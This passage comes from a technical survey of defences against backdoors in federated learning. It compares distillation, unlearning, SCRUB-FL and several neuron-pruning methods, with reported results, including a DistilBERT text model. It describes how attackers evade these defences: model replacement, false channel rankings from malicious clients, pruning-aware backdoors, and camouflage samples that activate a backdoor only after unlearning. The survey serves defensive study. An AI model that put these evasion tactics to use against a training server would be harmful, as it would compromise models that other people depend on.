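Clean images don't contain the trigger, so it is not obvious why training on them should change a model's response to it. Li and colleagues argue that because the attention map combines all the channels, backdoor channels receive a training signal even when clean images do not activate them. But the derivative of $|F_i|^2$ is $2F_i$, which is zero for a silent channel, so this explanation works only for channels that clean images activate at least weakly. Li and colleagues also suggest that data augmentation may explain some of the success of plain fine-tuning. Randomly cropped images have black edges that may resemble a black-and-white trigger, and since these images keep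 their correct labels, the model unlearns the trigger. NAD uses the same augmentation, so it may also benefit, but only against triggers that resemble these edges.

A larger $\beta$ removes more of the backdoor but also lowers accuracy more. At $\beta = 50{,}000$ the model lost more than half of its accuracy. Li and colleagues advise raising $\beta$ until clean accuracy falls to the lowest acceptable level, which requires no knowledge of the attack. In their main tests, however, they chose a different $\beta$ for each attack, so 7.2% is probably optimistic for a defender who doesn't know which attack was used. If training runs too long, the student starts to copy what remains of the backdoor in the teacher, so they recommend stopping when validation accuracy levels off, after about five passes.

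Later tests of NAD were less favourable. Pang, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Cleansing with Unlabeled Data*, ran it with 2,500 labelled images on a different network and measured average attack success rates of 11.3% on CIFAR-10 and 31.8% on GTSRB. One GTSRB attack, which overlaid a strong wave pattern on the image, still succeeded 96.6% of the time. Xia, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Eliminating Backdoor Triggers for Deep Neural Networks Using Attention Relation Graph Distillation*, also found that attacks succeeded too often after NAD, and proposed matching the relations between attention maps as well.

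### Re-initialising part of the student

The method that Pang and colleagues propose needs no labels. The suspect model serves as the teacher without any retraining. The student is a copy in which the server has replaced some of the weights with random ones. For layer $l$, the server draws a random mask $m_l$ of zeros and ones, with a share $\delta_l$ of ones, and sets

$$W_l^S = (1-m_l)\odot W_l^T + m_l \odot R_l$$

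where $W_l^T$ are the teacher's weights, $R_l$ are random weights and $\odot$ multiplies element by element. The student then learns to match the teacher's softened probabilities on clean images, using the same Kullback–Leibler divergence as FedDF.

The random weights are meant to break the connection between the trigger and the target class. Distillation on clean images then restores the model's ordinary behaviour without restoring that connection. The student keeps most of the old weights so that it doesn't have to relearn the whole task.

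Pang and colleagues randomised mostly the later layers, which preserved the classes and partly disrupted the backdoor. When they randomised only the early layers, images of different classes became hard to tell apart while the trigger still worked. They randomised 1% of the weights in the first layers, rising to 27% in the last two blocks, and 10% in the final classification layer, for a total of about a fifth of all the weights. The exact schedule seems to matter little. On CIFAR-10, the rising schedule gave 3.7% attack success and 91.6% accuracy, and spreading the same total evenly over the layers gave 3.9% and 91.4%. Concentrating it in the early layers, though, lowered attack success to 2.1% but also lowered accuracy by five points.

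They tested six attacks and trained 14 backdoored models for each. Using 2,500 unlabelled images, they reduced average attack success from 97.2% to 3.7% on CIFAR-10 and from 97.5% to 0.5% on GTSRB, and accuracy fell by about one point on each. The six competing methods all used labels. Two of them reduced attack success further on CIFAR-10, but they lowered accuracy by 2.6 and 5.1 points.

An operator without images from the clients' own domain can try others, with less reliable results. These are the figures for cleaning CIFAR-10 models:

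| Reference images | Average attack success | Highest for any one attack | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3.7% | 9.9% | 91.6% |
| GTSRB traffic signs | 18.0% | 83.9% | 82.6% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, 2,500 photographs | 15.3% | 61.8% | 91.1% |
| ImageNet selection, 20,000 photographs in 1,000 classes | 9.7% | 22.6% | 92.0% |

Clean accuracy does not reveal these failures. With the Tiny-ImageNet photographs, the model kept almost all of its accuracy, yet an attack that blends faint noise into the image still succeeded 61.8% of the time. Adding more photographs from outside the domain made three attacks with faint triggers more successful. Pang and colleagues suspect that some internet photographs contain light noise similar to those triggers. Variety helped more than quantity. With the total fixed at 2,000 images, attack success tended to fall as the number of classes rose.

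Re-initialisation is unlikely to stop the natural triggers that Lee and colleagues used, which worked even on students that inherited none of the teacher's weights.

### What changes in federated learning

Both methods were developed for someone who has obtained a backdoored model from an outside supplier. A federated server can run them too, but it may lack the data. Li and colleagues used clean images from the original training set, and Pang and colleagues got their best results with images from the same dataset. The server would have to collect such images separately. With only 1% of the training data, the low end of the limit that Fenaux and colleagues suggest, the model still misclassified more than a third of triggered inputs as the attacker wanted after NAD.

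Some evidence also suggests that NAD does worse on federated models. In *Unlearning Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning*, Wu, Zhu and colleagues compared NAD with their own method on models trained by ten clients, one of them malicious. NAD reduced attack success by 97.6 points on MNIST but by only 70.1 points on CIFAR-10, where it also lowered accuracy by 14.4 points. In its developers' tests, it had lowered accuracy by only 2.7 points. The networks and settings differed, so federated training may not be the cause.

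Honest clients have clean data, and several methods have them clean the model. In *Fed-NAD*, each honest client trains a teacher on its own data and uses it to purify the model during local training. In *SPFL* (2023), clients guide the aggregated model with features from an earlier, locally purified one. These methods add work for every honest client, and malicious clients can skip it. A client's teacher may also be poor. Li and colleagues found that a teacher trained from scratch on 5% of the data removed most backdoors but significantly reduced the student's accuracy, and a client whose data cover only a few classes would probably produce a worse teacher. *PFL-ALP* tries to handle non-IID data by adding clustering at the server and knowledge from each client's personalised model.

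In *BadCleaner*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) clean the joint model by distilling from several teachers on a small set of unlabelled clean data. They also use attention transfer to draw the model's attention away from trigger regions. They claim in the abstract that the method lowers the success of state-of-the-art attacks without reducing the model's performance, but give no figures there. Losing no performance would be a clear improvement on NAD. Zhang, Wang and colleagues, in *MultiKD*, apply the same idea to federated learning on graphs, and Li, Wu and Li (2025), in *DSBP*, propose a multi-teacher method for servers that have no clean samples.

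### Subtracting a known attacker's updates

If the server has identified the attackers and kept a record of their updates, it can remove their contribution directly. This is a form of federated unlearning, which aims to make a global model behave as if certain clients had never taken part. The method that Wu and colleagues developed has two steps. The server first subtracts everything that attacker $i$ contributed over $K$ rounds with $N$ clients:

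$$M'_K = M_K - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{K} \Delta M_{t,i}$$

Here $M_K$ is the final global model and $\Delta M_{t,i}$ is the attacker's update in round $t$. If the attacker's changes to one parameter add up to 2.0 and there are ten clients, the server lowers that parameter by 0.2. This subtraction treats the attacker as a client that took part but sent updates of zero. Recalculating each average over the other $N-1$ clients would enlarge their updates by a factor of $N/(N-1)$, which distorts the model more when there are few clients.

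The subtraction usually damages the model. Honest clients computed their later updates from a global model that already included the attacker's changes, and they would have sent different updates without them. The server can't calculate that difference without repeating the training. So in the second step it repairs the damage by distillation, with the old global model as teacher and the subtracted model as student. On unlabelled images $x$, the student minimises

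$$T^2\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\sigma(M_K(x)/T)\,\|\,\sigma(M'_K(x)/T)\big)$$

Unlike the student in FedDF, this student has lost its own backdoor before distillation starts. The teacher still has the backdoor, but the reference images don't activate it, so the repair doesn't teach it to the student again.

Wu and colleagues tested this with ten clients, one of them malicious, all taking part in every round and holding IID data. The reference data came from the same source and were as numerous as one client's. Each cell gives clean accuracy and then attack success:

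| Model | CIFAR-10, VGG16 network | GTSRB, AlexNet network | IMDB film reviews, DistilBERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored global model | 84.1% / 96.2% | 99.7% / 96.0% | 92.4% / 100% |
| After subtraction | 32.9% / 0.0% | 11.2% / 0.0% | 91.6% / 5.6% |
| After distillation | 84.8% / 2.2% | 99.2% / 0.0% | 92.9% / 7.5% |
| Retrained without the attacker | 84.3% / 3.8% | 99.6% / 0.0% | 92.4% / 8.9% |
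| Backdoored model, more training by honest clients | 84.2% / 94.3% | 99.7% / 86.5% | 92.2% / 100% |
| Distilled into a student with random weights | 78.6% / 1.7% | 98.3% / 7.5% | 88.1% / 12.3% |

Expelling the attacker and continuing to train barely weakened the backdoor. Distilling into a randomly initialized student removed most of it but reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 and the film reviews, so starting the student from the subtracted model is worthwhile.

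Honest clients trained on top of the backdoored model, so their updates may carry traces of the backdoor that subtraction leaves behind. Wu and colleagues therefore go too far in saying that subtraction guarantees complete removal because only the attacker's updates put the backdoor in. An attack success rate of zero is also weak evidence of removal when the model's accuracy is only 11.2%. Better evidence is that attack success stays low after distillation restores the accuracy, about as low as after retraining from scratch. The result also held on MNIST with non-IID clients, where attack success stayed below 0.2% after distillation.

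The method depends on finding enough of the attackers. In a test on MNIST, four malicious clients each planted one part of a shared trigger, and the complete trigger kept working until the server unlearned at least two of them. When the four clients planted separate backdoors with different target classes, subtracting one client's updates left the other three backdoors intact, but distillation then reduced them to a low level. So distillation can sometimes weaken a backdoor already in the student, though it failed to do so with the shared trigger.

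The reference data can also contain triggers. On MNIST, the repaired model stayed clean as long as fewer than 10% of the reference images contained triggers. Wu and colleagues consider this a comfortable margin because natural triggers, such as unusually painted cars, are much rarer. But the margin may not apply to other triggers, since the natural patterns that Lee and colleagues used were also rarer than 10% and still transferred the backdoor to the student.

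The server must start keeping records before it suspects any client. According to *Federated Unlearning* (2024), a survey, this kind of method requires a full history of client updates. Wu and colleagues point out that a running total for each client is enough, so storage grows with the number of clients but not with rounds. Either way, the server has to know which client sent each update, and secure aggregation prevents that.

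Unlearning can itself activate a backdoor. In the attack described in *BadFU* (2025), camouflage samples hide the backdoor until unlearning, so the malicious client's updates look benign during training. A server should therefore be careful about unlearning data at a client's request and test the model again afterwards.

### SCRUB-FL

Wehbi, Arisdakessian and colleagues (2026), in *SCRUB-FL*, avoid having to identify the attackers by collecting information about possible triggers during training. In each round, every client taking part does the following:

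1. It trains the classifier as usual.
2. For each class, it looks for images whose internal features stand out. One test measures how far each image lies along the direction in which the features vary most, and flags those more than 1.5 standard deviations above the mean. Another splits the images into two clusters by their activations and flags the smaller one.
3. It trains a small generative adversarial network on all the flagged images. This is a pair of networks in which a generator learns to produce images that the other network can't distinguish from real ones.
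4. It sends the generator's parameters to the server along with the classifier.

The server averages the generators as well as the classifiers. After training ends, it uses the averaged generator to produce 1,000 images $x_g$, which should resemble triggered inputs. It then trains the classifier $f$ for ten passes on

$$3\,\mathrm{CE}(f(x_g), u) + \mathrm{CE}(f(x), y)$$

where $u$ gives every class the same probability, and $x$ and $y$ come from 500 clean, labelled images. The first term teaches the model to have no preference when it sees something like a trigger, while the second preserves its ordinary accuracy.

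The tests used 100 clients with non-IID data, 20 of them in each round. Between 20% and 40% of all clients were malicious and put pixel patches on 30% of their images. The attacks used one trigger with one target, several triggers with different targets, or several triggers that worked only together. The averages over all of them were:

| Defence | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 attack success | GTSRB accuracy | GTSRB attack success |
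|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.7% | 98.4% | 96.2% | 99.1% |
| FLAME (filtering, clipping and noise) | 57.0% | 67.9% | 65.2% | 47.2% |
| Pruning, then fine-tuning | 72.7% | 8.7% | 42.4% | 9.8% |
| SCRUB-FL | 77.9% | 4.0% | 91.2% | 3.9% |

The comparison may understate how well pruning works on GTSRB. Pang and colleagues found that pruning followed by fine-tuning kept 99.7% accuracy there but left attack success at 51.8%, so the result depends heavily on the settings.

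It's also unclear how much of SCRUB-FL's success comes from the generator. Wehbi and colleagues removed each of the two detection tests in turn, and attack success stayed below 10% each time. They did not try training on the 500 clean images alone, although fine-tuning by itself can weaken a backdoor considerably. The clustering test always flags the smaller cluster, even when no image is poisoned, so an honest client may flag almost half of its data. The averaged generator therefore presumably learns a lot about unusual clean images as well as triggers. The 500 clean images came from the test set, which could slightly inflate the reported accuracy if the final measurement included them.

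The most serious weakness is the assumption that malicious clients follow the protocol. Wehbi and colleagues let them poison their data but not change the training, and say that clients can't see or influence which images are flagged. An attacker who controls a client's device could get around this by training the generator only on clean images. The assumption also rules out model replacement.

### Requirements and ways to fail

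| Method | Clean data at the server | Identity of attackers | Stored history | Extra client work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAD | Labelled, 5% of the training data in the main tests | Not needed | None | None |
| Partly re-initialised student | Unlabelled, 2,500 images in the main tests | Not needed | None | None |
| Subtraction, then distillation | Unlabelled, as much as one client holds | Needed | Total of each client's updates | None |
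| SCRUB-FL | Labelled, 500 images | Not needed | Averaged generator | Detection and generator training in every round |

BadCleaner also works with a small amount of unlabelled data. The published attack success rates cannot be used to rank the methods, because the attacks, networks and amounts of data all differed.

A server without labels or a record of updates can use the partly re-initialised student if its images are similar to the clients' data. If the server has labels, NAD may have an advantage against natural triggers. For example, training on a green car labelled as a car counteracts a backdoor that makes the model classify green cars as birds, whereas a method that only copies the old model's answers would reinforce the backdoor on the same image. This advantage remains a conjecture because none of the main tests of these four methods used a natural trigger.

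A low attack success rate doesn't mean that triggered inputs receive the right label. SCRUB-FL trains the model to make low-confidence predictions on them, so a trigger could still cause errors other than the ones the attacker chose. An operator should also measure how often the cleaned model classifies triggered inputs correctly.

If the server cleans the model between rounds, the choice of method also depends on whether the attackers are still present. A server that has identified them for subtraction can exclude them from later rounds. The other three methods leave them free to attack again, and a server that used re-initialisation would have to relearn about a fifth of the model's weights in every round.

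## Pruning dormant neurons chosen by the clients

A server that re-initialises part of a model picks the weights mostly at random, because it hasn't identified which of them hold the backdoor. When pruning, the server tries to find the neurons responsible and delete only those. Ordinary accuracy depends little on dormant neurons, so if the backdoor relies on them, the server can delete them with little loss of accuracy.

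### Fine-Pruning

Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg developed the method in *Fine-Pruning* (2018) for a user who has outsourced the training of a model and doesn't trust the result. The user runs clean validation inputs through the model and records the average activation of each neuron (here, a whole channel) in the last convolutional layer. The user then deletes channels one at a time, starting with the least active, until validation accuracy has fallen by a set amount.

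Pruning goes through roughly three phases. The first removes channels that neither clean nor triggered inputs activate, so clean accuracy and attack success don't change. The second removes channels that only triggered inputs activate, so attack success falls sharply while clean accuracy holds. The third removes channels that clean inputs need, so clean accuracy drops, which is the signal to stop.

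When accuracy was allowed to fall by at most 4%, pruning cut attack success from 99% to 0% in a face-recognition model whose trigger was a pair of sunglasses. Attack success fell from 77% to 13% for spoken digits with added noise, and from 98% to 35% for traffic signs with a sticky note on them. The traffic-sign attack was harder to stop because any wrong answer counted as a success. The backdoors failed only after pruning had removed 68–82% of the channels, which shows that these networks had a lot of spare capacity.

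Liu and colleagues follow pruning with fine-tuning on clean data, which restores lost accuracy and gives the method its name. Fine-tuning alone left attack success at 43.5% for speech and 92.1% for traffic signs, compared with 2.0% and 28.8% when pruning came first. The neurons in these networks output zero when their input is negative, and gradient descent doesn't change a neuron that outputs zero on every training example. Fine-tuning on clean data therefore doesn't change the dormant neurons that hold the backdoor. In the face-recognition model, though, fine-tuning alone removed the backdoor completely, presumably because clean images activated some of the neurons behind it.

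### How the clients choose

A federated server rarely has clean data that represent what all the clients hold. If it measured activations on a poor sample, it would delete channels that matter to clients whose data the sample misses. *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* therefore has the clients measure activations on their own data. Wu, Yang and colleagues, in *Toward Cleansing Backdoored Neural Networks in Federated Learning* (2022), present a revised version of the same method. It starts once training has ended:

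1. The server sends the global model to the clients. Each client runs the model on its own training data and records the average activation of every channel in the last convolutional layer.
2. Each client turns these averages into a ranking or a vote. In a ranking, the least active channel gets 1 and the most active gets $C$, the number of channels. In a vote, the server sets a pruning rate $p$, and the client gives 0 ("prune") to that share of the channels, taking the least active, and 1 ("keep") to the rest.
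3. The server averages the reports of all $N$ clients for each channel $i$, which gives a mean rank $R_i$ or a mean vote $V_i$:

$$R_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} R_{i,n}, \qquad V_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} V_{i,n}$$

4. The server deletes channels in order, starting with the lowest value, and measures accuracy on a small validation set as it goes. It stops when accuracy drops by more than 1% from one measurement to the next.
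5. The server looks at the remaining weights in the same layer, computes their mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and sets to zero every weight outside $\mu \pm \Delta\sigma$. It starts with a large $\Delta$ and lowers it until validation accuracy falls too far.
6. If accuracy has suffered, the clients fine-tune the pruned model by ordinary federated training, usually for about ten rounds.
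7. The server zeroes extreme weights again, because malicious clients also take part in the fine-tuning.

The 2022 algorithm leaves out step 5 when the clients fine-tune, and zeroes extreme weights only at the end. Both versions prune the least active channels first, but they describe the sorting order in a way that is easy to read backwards.

The clients send ranks or votes instead of raw activations because raw values could reveal something about a client's data, and a malicious client could report a value large enough to dominate the average. A vote reveals less than a ranking and gives each client less influence, but the server has to choose a pruning rate before the clients vote. Rates between 30% and 70% worked well in the experiments. If the server has to try several rates, it needs another exchange with the clients for each one.

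The server still needs validation data for steps 4, 5 and 7, though less than it would need to measure activations itself. It can detect a drop in overall accuracy with a small set, even one that lacks an example of everything a channel responds to. A server with no validation set can instead send the combined order back to the clients and ask them to report their accuracy at different pruning rates.

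### Two backdoors in the same network

Wu and colleagues tested the method on MNIST with ten clients, each holding images of only three of the ten digits. The network had 50 channels in its last convolutional layer. The attacker added a small pattern of pixels to images of one digit, trained its model to classify them as another digit, and used model replacement so that the backdoor would survive averaging.

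When the attacker wanted the model to read a 9 as a 1, the server pruned 37 of the 50 channels by ranking. Attack success fell from 100% to 0.4%, and clean accuracy fell from 98.2% to 96.2%. When the attacker wanted the model to read a 9 as a 0, the server pruned 35 channels. Clean accuracy also fell to 96.2%, but attack success stayed at 100%.

The likely reason is that the second backdoor used channels that the model also needs to recognize ordinary digits. Such channels are active on clean images, so they come late in the pruning order. Accuracy fell before the server reached them, so the server stopped pruning and left the backdoor intact. Further pruning would eventually have reduced attack success, but only after the model had become too inaccurate to use.

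Pruning alone usually failed in this way. Across 18 pairs of digits, it brought attack success below 10% in five cases when the clients ranked channels and in seven when they voted. Attack success always ended either below 7% or above 97%, and a small difference in the pruning order could decide which. When the backdoor made the model read a 1 as a 9, the server pruned 38 channels under both methods. The backdoor still worked 99.9% of the time after ranking, but only 0.3% of the time after voting. The two extra successes for voting are therefore weak evidence that it is better.

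Wu and colleagues attribute the difference between cases to the digits the attacker chose, but the trigger matters too. They repeated the attack that makes the model read a 9 as a 1, which pruning had defeated, using five trigger patterns of one to nine pixels. Pruning by itself removed only the nine-pixel backdoor, and the other four still worked at least 96.9% of the time. An operator can't conclude from one successful test that pruning will work against the next attack, even on the same network and the same pair of classes.

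### Zeroing extreme weights

The step that zeroes extreme weights targets backdoors that survive pruning. Wu and colleagues argue that after pruning, the channels that support the correct class outnumber those that support the attacker's. Suppose ten channels each add 1 to the score of the correct class and two backdoor channels support the attacker's class. The two must add more than 5 each for the attacker's class to score higher, which requires unusually large inputs or unusually large weights. The server normalises the model's inputs to limit their range and zeroes the extreme weights. If the weights followed a normal distribution, $\Delta = 3$ would zero about 0.3% of them.

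The table gives clean accuracy and then attack success, averaged over 18 backdoors on MNIST and nine on each of the other datasets. The MNIST figures for pruning alone are averages of the ranking results.

| Steps | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.3% / 99.7% | 88.1% / 99.7% | 72.4% / 87.6% |
| Pruning alone | 95.8% / 72.4% | 82.8% / 23.6% | 71.9% / 46.6% |
| Zeroing alone | 97.5% / 42.5% | not reported | not reported |
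| Pruning, then zeroing | 94.4% / 8.4% | 82.5% / 1.9% | 71.1% / 13.0% |
| Pruning, fine-tuning, then zeroing | 96.9% / 4.7% | 86.4% / 6.4% | 71.5% / 32.7% |

On MNIST, zeroing extreme weights weakened the backdoors more than pruning did and reduced accuracy less. It also requires no input from the clients, so a server can apply it under secure aggregation. But it was unreliable by itself. On a small network with 16 channels in the last convolutional layer, it reduced average attack success to 3.2% with almost no loss of accuracy. On the network with 50 channels, attack success ranged from 0.3% to 99.2%. Wu and colleagues suggest that a larger network lets a backdoor spread over many redundant channels, none of which needs an extreme weight. That would explain why combining the two steps works so much better than either alone. Pruning removes the redundant channels, and the backdoor then depends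 on a few strong weights.

The combination also had some poor results that the averages obscure. After pruning, fine-tuning and zeroing on MNIST, the attack that made the model read a 3 as a 9 still succeeded 26.3% of the time.

The CIFAR-10 tests used DBA, the split-trigger attack, with four of the ten clients malicious. The unpruned model was only 72.4% accurate, so these results are weak evidence of how a well-trained model would behave. It's also unclear which network produced them. The 2020 version describes one with four convolutional layers and three fully connected ones, while the 2022 version names VGG11, a standard network with more layers, and reports the same numbers.

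Wu and colleagues compared their method with Neural Cleanse, which reconstructs a possible trigger and uses it to remove the backdoor. They gave Neural Cleanse the test images as clean data. It did about as well as their method on MNIST but left attack success at 94.7% on Fashion-MNIST and 47.9% on CIFAR-10.

### False reports from malicious clients

A malicious client can report that the backdoor channels are highly active, so that the server leaves them until last. One such client has little effect. Suppose that nine honest clients rank a backdoor channel fifth of 50 and the attacker ranks it fiftieth. Its mean rank is

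$$R_i = \frac{9 \times 5 + 50}{10} = 9.5$$

and a server that prunes 35 channels will still delete it. Wu and colleagues tested false rankings with 10% of the clients malicious and found almost no effect on the result. An attacker may not even need to lie. If it measures activations on a dataset that includes its own triggered images, the backdoor channels really are active.

With more attackers, pruning no longer found the backdoor channels. Wu and colleagues say that an attacker would need a majority of the clients to manipulate the vote, but on non-IID data a minority might be enough. When each client holds three of the ten digits, only about three clients in ten hold any given digit. A channel that helps to recognise only 7s would get about three votes to keep it, while four malicious clients could give a backdoor channel four votes. The server would then delete the useful channel first,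 accuracy would fall, and pruning would stop before it reached the backdoor.

On MNIST, the full procedure was more robust and removed most backdoors even when more than half of the clients were malicious, because zeroing extreme weights doesn't depend on the clients' reports. An attacker can try to avoid that step by removing extreme weights from its own model during training. Wu and colleagues found that most of the defense's effect then came from pruning, because a backdoor without extreme weights had to spread into dormant channels. They also tried a pruning-aware attack, which places the backdoor in channels that clean inputs need, and reported that zeroing extreme weights weakened it. But they describe these as separate attacks, and a backdoor that uses channels clean inputs need and also avoids extreme weights might survive both steps, although training one may be difficult.

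If the server has no validation set, malicious clients could make it stop pruning too early by reporting that accuracy collapses after the first few deletions. Taking the median of the reported accuracies would limit this as long as most clients are honest.

### A stopping rule that cannot see the backdoor

The server has no triggered images, so it must use clean accuracy alone to decide when to stop pruning, and it cannot tell whether it stopped just before or just after removing the backdoor. It has the same problem when choosing $\Delta$. In the tests with five pixel patterns, a fixed $\Delta$ of 3 after pruning left attack success at 34.8% and 32.9% for two patterns and below 2% for the other three. The server would have measured an accuracy of about 95–97% in all five cases.

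The pruning rule also doesn't limit the total loss of accuracy. It compares each measurement with the one before, so 20 deletions that each lower accuracy by 0.4 percentage points would never trigger it, despite a total loss of 8 points. In one MNIST case, accuracy fell from 97.2% to 90.6% during pruning, while attack success stayed at 100%. The rule in *Fine-Pruning* is safer because it compares the pruned model with the original. A server should also check accuracy separately for each class. When few clients hold a class, the channels that serve it look dormant to most other clients, and a validation set with few examples of that class may not reveal the damage.

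Pruning more channels before stopping is not a reliable solution, because the model's accuracy increasingly depends on the channels that remain. An operator who is willing to lose more accuracy can probably remove more of the backdoor by lowering $\Delta$, which deletes single weights instead of whole channels.

### Attackers in the fine-tuning

During federated fine-tuning, the clients train the pruned model on their private data, and malicious clients can use those rounds to put the backdoor back. Zeroing extreme weights afterwards is meant to undo this. It worked on MNIST, where the model was more accurate and less vulnerable with fine-tuning than without. On Fashion-MNIST, fine-tuning raised accuracy by 3.9 points and attack success by 4.5. On CIFAR-10, it raised accuracy by only 0.4 points and attack success by almost 20 points, and four of the nine backdoors then worked between 45%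 and 50% of the time. An operator with results like these should skip the fine-tuning.

A server with clean labelled data can do the fine-tuning itself, which keeps attackers out of that step. Fenaux and colleagues do this with super-fine-tuning, a method from centralised training that varies the learning rate on a schedule. Yet a backdoor can partly return even when all the fine-tuning data are clean. Lin, Liu and colleagues, in *Unveiling and Mitigating Backdoor Vulnerabilities based on Unlearning Weight Changes* (2024), zeroed weights until the attack success of four backdoors fell to 0%. Ordinary fine-tuning on clean images then raised it to between 1.7% and 7.6%. Attack success should therefore be low in the released model, after any fine-tuning, and not only just after pruning.

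### Choosing neurons by sensitivity

The failures on MNIST suggest that low activation is a poor way to identify backdoor neurons. Wu and Wang (2021), in *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models*, choose neurons by how easily a small change to the model can make them cause errors. They began with backdoored CIFAR-10 models, multiplying each neuron's weights and biases by factors close to 1, chosen to maximize the model's errors on clean images. Backdoored models made more errors than a clean model under changes of the same size, and most of the wrong answers were the attacker's target class, even though no image contained a trigger. Such changes can apparently activate a backdoor neuron that is normally dormant.

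Adversarial Neuron Pruning (ANP) looks for a model that has lost this weakness. It gives every neuron a mask value $m$ between 0 and 1 that scales its weights $w$, leaves the biases $b$ in place, and solves

$$\min_{m \in [0,1]^n} \Big[\alpha\, L(m \odot w,\, b) + (1-\alpha) \max_{\delta,\,\xi \in [-\epsilon,\epsilon]^n} L\big((m+\delta)\odot w,\, (1+\xi)\odot b\big)\Big]$$

Here $L$ is the classification loss on clean labelled images, $n$ is the number of neurons, and $\delta$ and $\xi$ are the changes to the weights and biases. The first term keeps the pruned model accurate. The second keeps it accurate under the most harmful relative changes of up to $\epsilon$. With $\epsilon = 0.4$, for example, a neuron's weights can vary between 0.6 and 1.4 times their original value while its mask is 1. The defender alternates between finding harmful changes and adjusting the masks, then deletes every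 neuron whose mask is below a threshold (0.2 in the main tests).

ANP can delete neurons in any layer, and it needs little data because there are few masks to fit. ResNet-18, the network in the main tests, has 11 million weights but only 4,810 neurons. With 500 clean labelled images, 1% of the CIFAR-10 training set, ANP reduced average attack success over six attacks from 97.6% to 1.2%, and accuracy fell by 1.5 points. Fine-Pruning with the same images left attack success at 21.3% and lowered accuracy by 2.0 points. In a small MNIST network, deleting two channels in the second layer reduced attack success to 0.43%, with accuracy at 99.04%. Pruning by activation rankings often removed 35 or more channels, frequently without success. The networks and attacks differ, but the contrast suggests that much of that pruning was wasted.

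However, the results depend on the settings. With $\epsilon = 0.4$, a one-step search for harmful changes left one attack with a 0.5% success rate, while a more thorough ten-step search left it at 31.3%. Wu and Wang explain that when the change is large and carefully chosen, too many neurons look suspicious and the backdoor neurons no longer stand out. A defender who doesn't have the trigger can't see this happen. They suggest choosing the settings by testing on a model with a known backdoor, and found that settings chosen for one attack also worked against another.

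### Choosing neurons by unlearning

The 2024 method, called Two-Stage Backdoor Defense (TSBD), finds backdoor neurons by making the model forget its ordinary task. The defender trains the model to increase its error on clean labelled images until accuracy is down to about 10%, and then measures how far each neuron's weights have moved:

$$\mathrm{NWC}_k = \sum_i \left|\theta^{\text{ul}}_{k,i} - \theta^{\text{bd}}_{k,i}\right|$$

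where $\theta^{\text{bd}}_{k,i}$ is weight $i$ of neuron $k$ in the original backdoored model and $\theta^{\text{ul}}_{k,i}$ is the same weight after unlearning. If a neuron has two weights and unlearning moves them by 0.3 and −0.2, its score is 0.5. The neurons that move most when a model unlearns clean images also tend to be those that move most when it unlearns triggered ones, so the defender can find them without a trigger.

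The defender then returns to the original model and selects the 15% of neurons with the highest scores. It sets to zero the 70% of all weights in those neurons that changed most. Finally, it fine-tunes on the clean images with a penalty on large gradients, because neurons in backdoored models have larger gradients than those in clean ones. In the test with four backdoors, this penalty kept attack success between 1.4% and 2.6% after fine-tuning.

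The tests covered eight attacks on CIFAR-10 and seven on Tiny-ImageNet, with 5% of the training data available to every defence. Each cell gives average clean accuracy and then average attack success:

| Defence | CIFAR-10 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.3% / 97.3% | 56.2% / 99.2% |
| Fine-Pruning | 91.8% / 54.7% | 52.1% / 65.1% |
| ANP | 91.0% / 36.5% | 52.9% / 40.2% |
| TSBD | 91.7% / 2.2% | 53.8% / 1.0% |

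ANP did far worse here than in its developers' tests, even though it had five times as much clean data on CIFAR-10. An attack that blends a pattern into the whole image still succeeded 84.9% of the time after ANP, compared with 0.5% in the earlier work. The exact triggers and network differed, and the later tests used recommended settings for ANP instead of tuning it to each attack. TSBD may also do much worse when other researchers test it. It was less effective when only 1% of the training images carried the trigger, possibly because a weaker backdoor changes less during unlearning. That could matter in federated learning, where a few malicious clients may hold a very small share of the data.

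The same experiments give more direct evidence against choosing neurons by activation. Lin and colleagues, who developed TSBD, compared the neurons each method would remove with those a trigger affected most. Unlearning scores gave the closest match at every pruning rate they tried, ahead of average activation and ANP's masks. Neurons with high unlearning scores also tended to be active on both clean and triggered images, which supports the explanation that backdoors and ordinary classification can share neurons.

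### Using these criteria in federated learning

Descriptions of pruning in federated learning still mostly assume that the backdoor and the main task activate different neurons. Hu and colleagues say that pruning rests on this assumption. *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (2025), a survey, describes pruning as removing neurons that clean data do not activate, and warns that it may work less well against attackers who plan for it. On MNIST, the assumption failed in at least 11 of the 18 cases, even though no attacker was trying to defeat pruning.

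*FLAIN* (2024) keeps low activation as the criterion but changes what the server does to the neurons it finds. It works on a fully connected layer after training has ended. For each input neuron with low activation, the server reverses the change that training made to its weights:

$$w_i' = w_{0,i} - \Delta w_i, \qquad \Delta w_i = w_i - w_{0,i}$$

where $w_{0,i}$ are the weights at the start of training and $w_i$ those at the end. A weight that began at 0.1 and ended at 0.5 becomes −0.3, while pruning would make it 0. If training with the attacker pushed that weight towards the target class, the reversed weight now pushes away from it, which could help to cancel what other neurons contribute to the backdoor. The server has to keep the initial weights. A backdoor in neurons that clean inputs activate strongly would still escape, because the server never selects them.

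ANP and TSBD need only the finished global model and clean labelled images, so a server could run either one under secure aggregation and without help from the clients. However, they were tested on centrally trained models, using clean images from the original training set. A federated model may behave differently, and the server may not have such good images. A federated model can also lose much of its accuracy when pruned, as happened on traffic signs in the SCRUB-FL tests.

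A server without suitable images could ask clients to compute ANP's masks or TSBD's scores on their own data and send the results to be averaged. This would improve the pruning criterion, but the server would still have to trust the clients. Malicious clients could protect backdoor neurons with false masks, just as they can with false rankings, and honest clients whose data covers only a few classes would disagree about which neurons matter.

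## Clipping updates and adding noise at the server

Unlike pruning, clipping and adding noise don't require the server to find the neurons that hold the backdoor. The server limits how far any client can move the global model and then adds a little noise to every parameter, whether or not it suspects an attack. The drawback is that the server treats honest updates the same way as malicious ones.

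### The procedure

In each round the server receives models $w_{t+1}^k$ from $K$ clients and does the following:

1. It computes each client's update, $\Delta_k = w_{t+1}^k - w_t$, and the update's length $\|\Delta_k\|_2$, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries.
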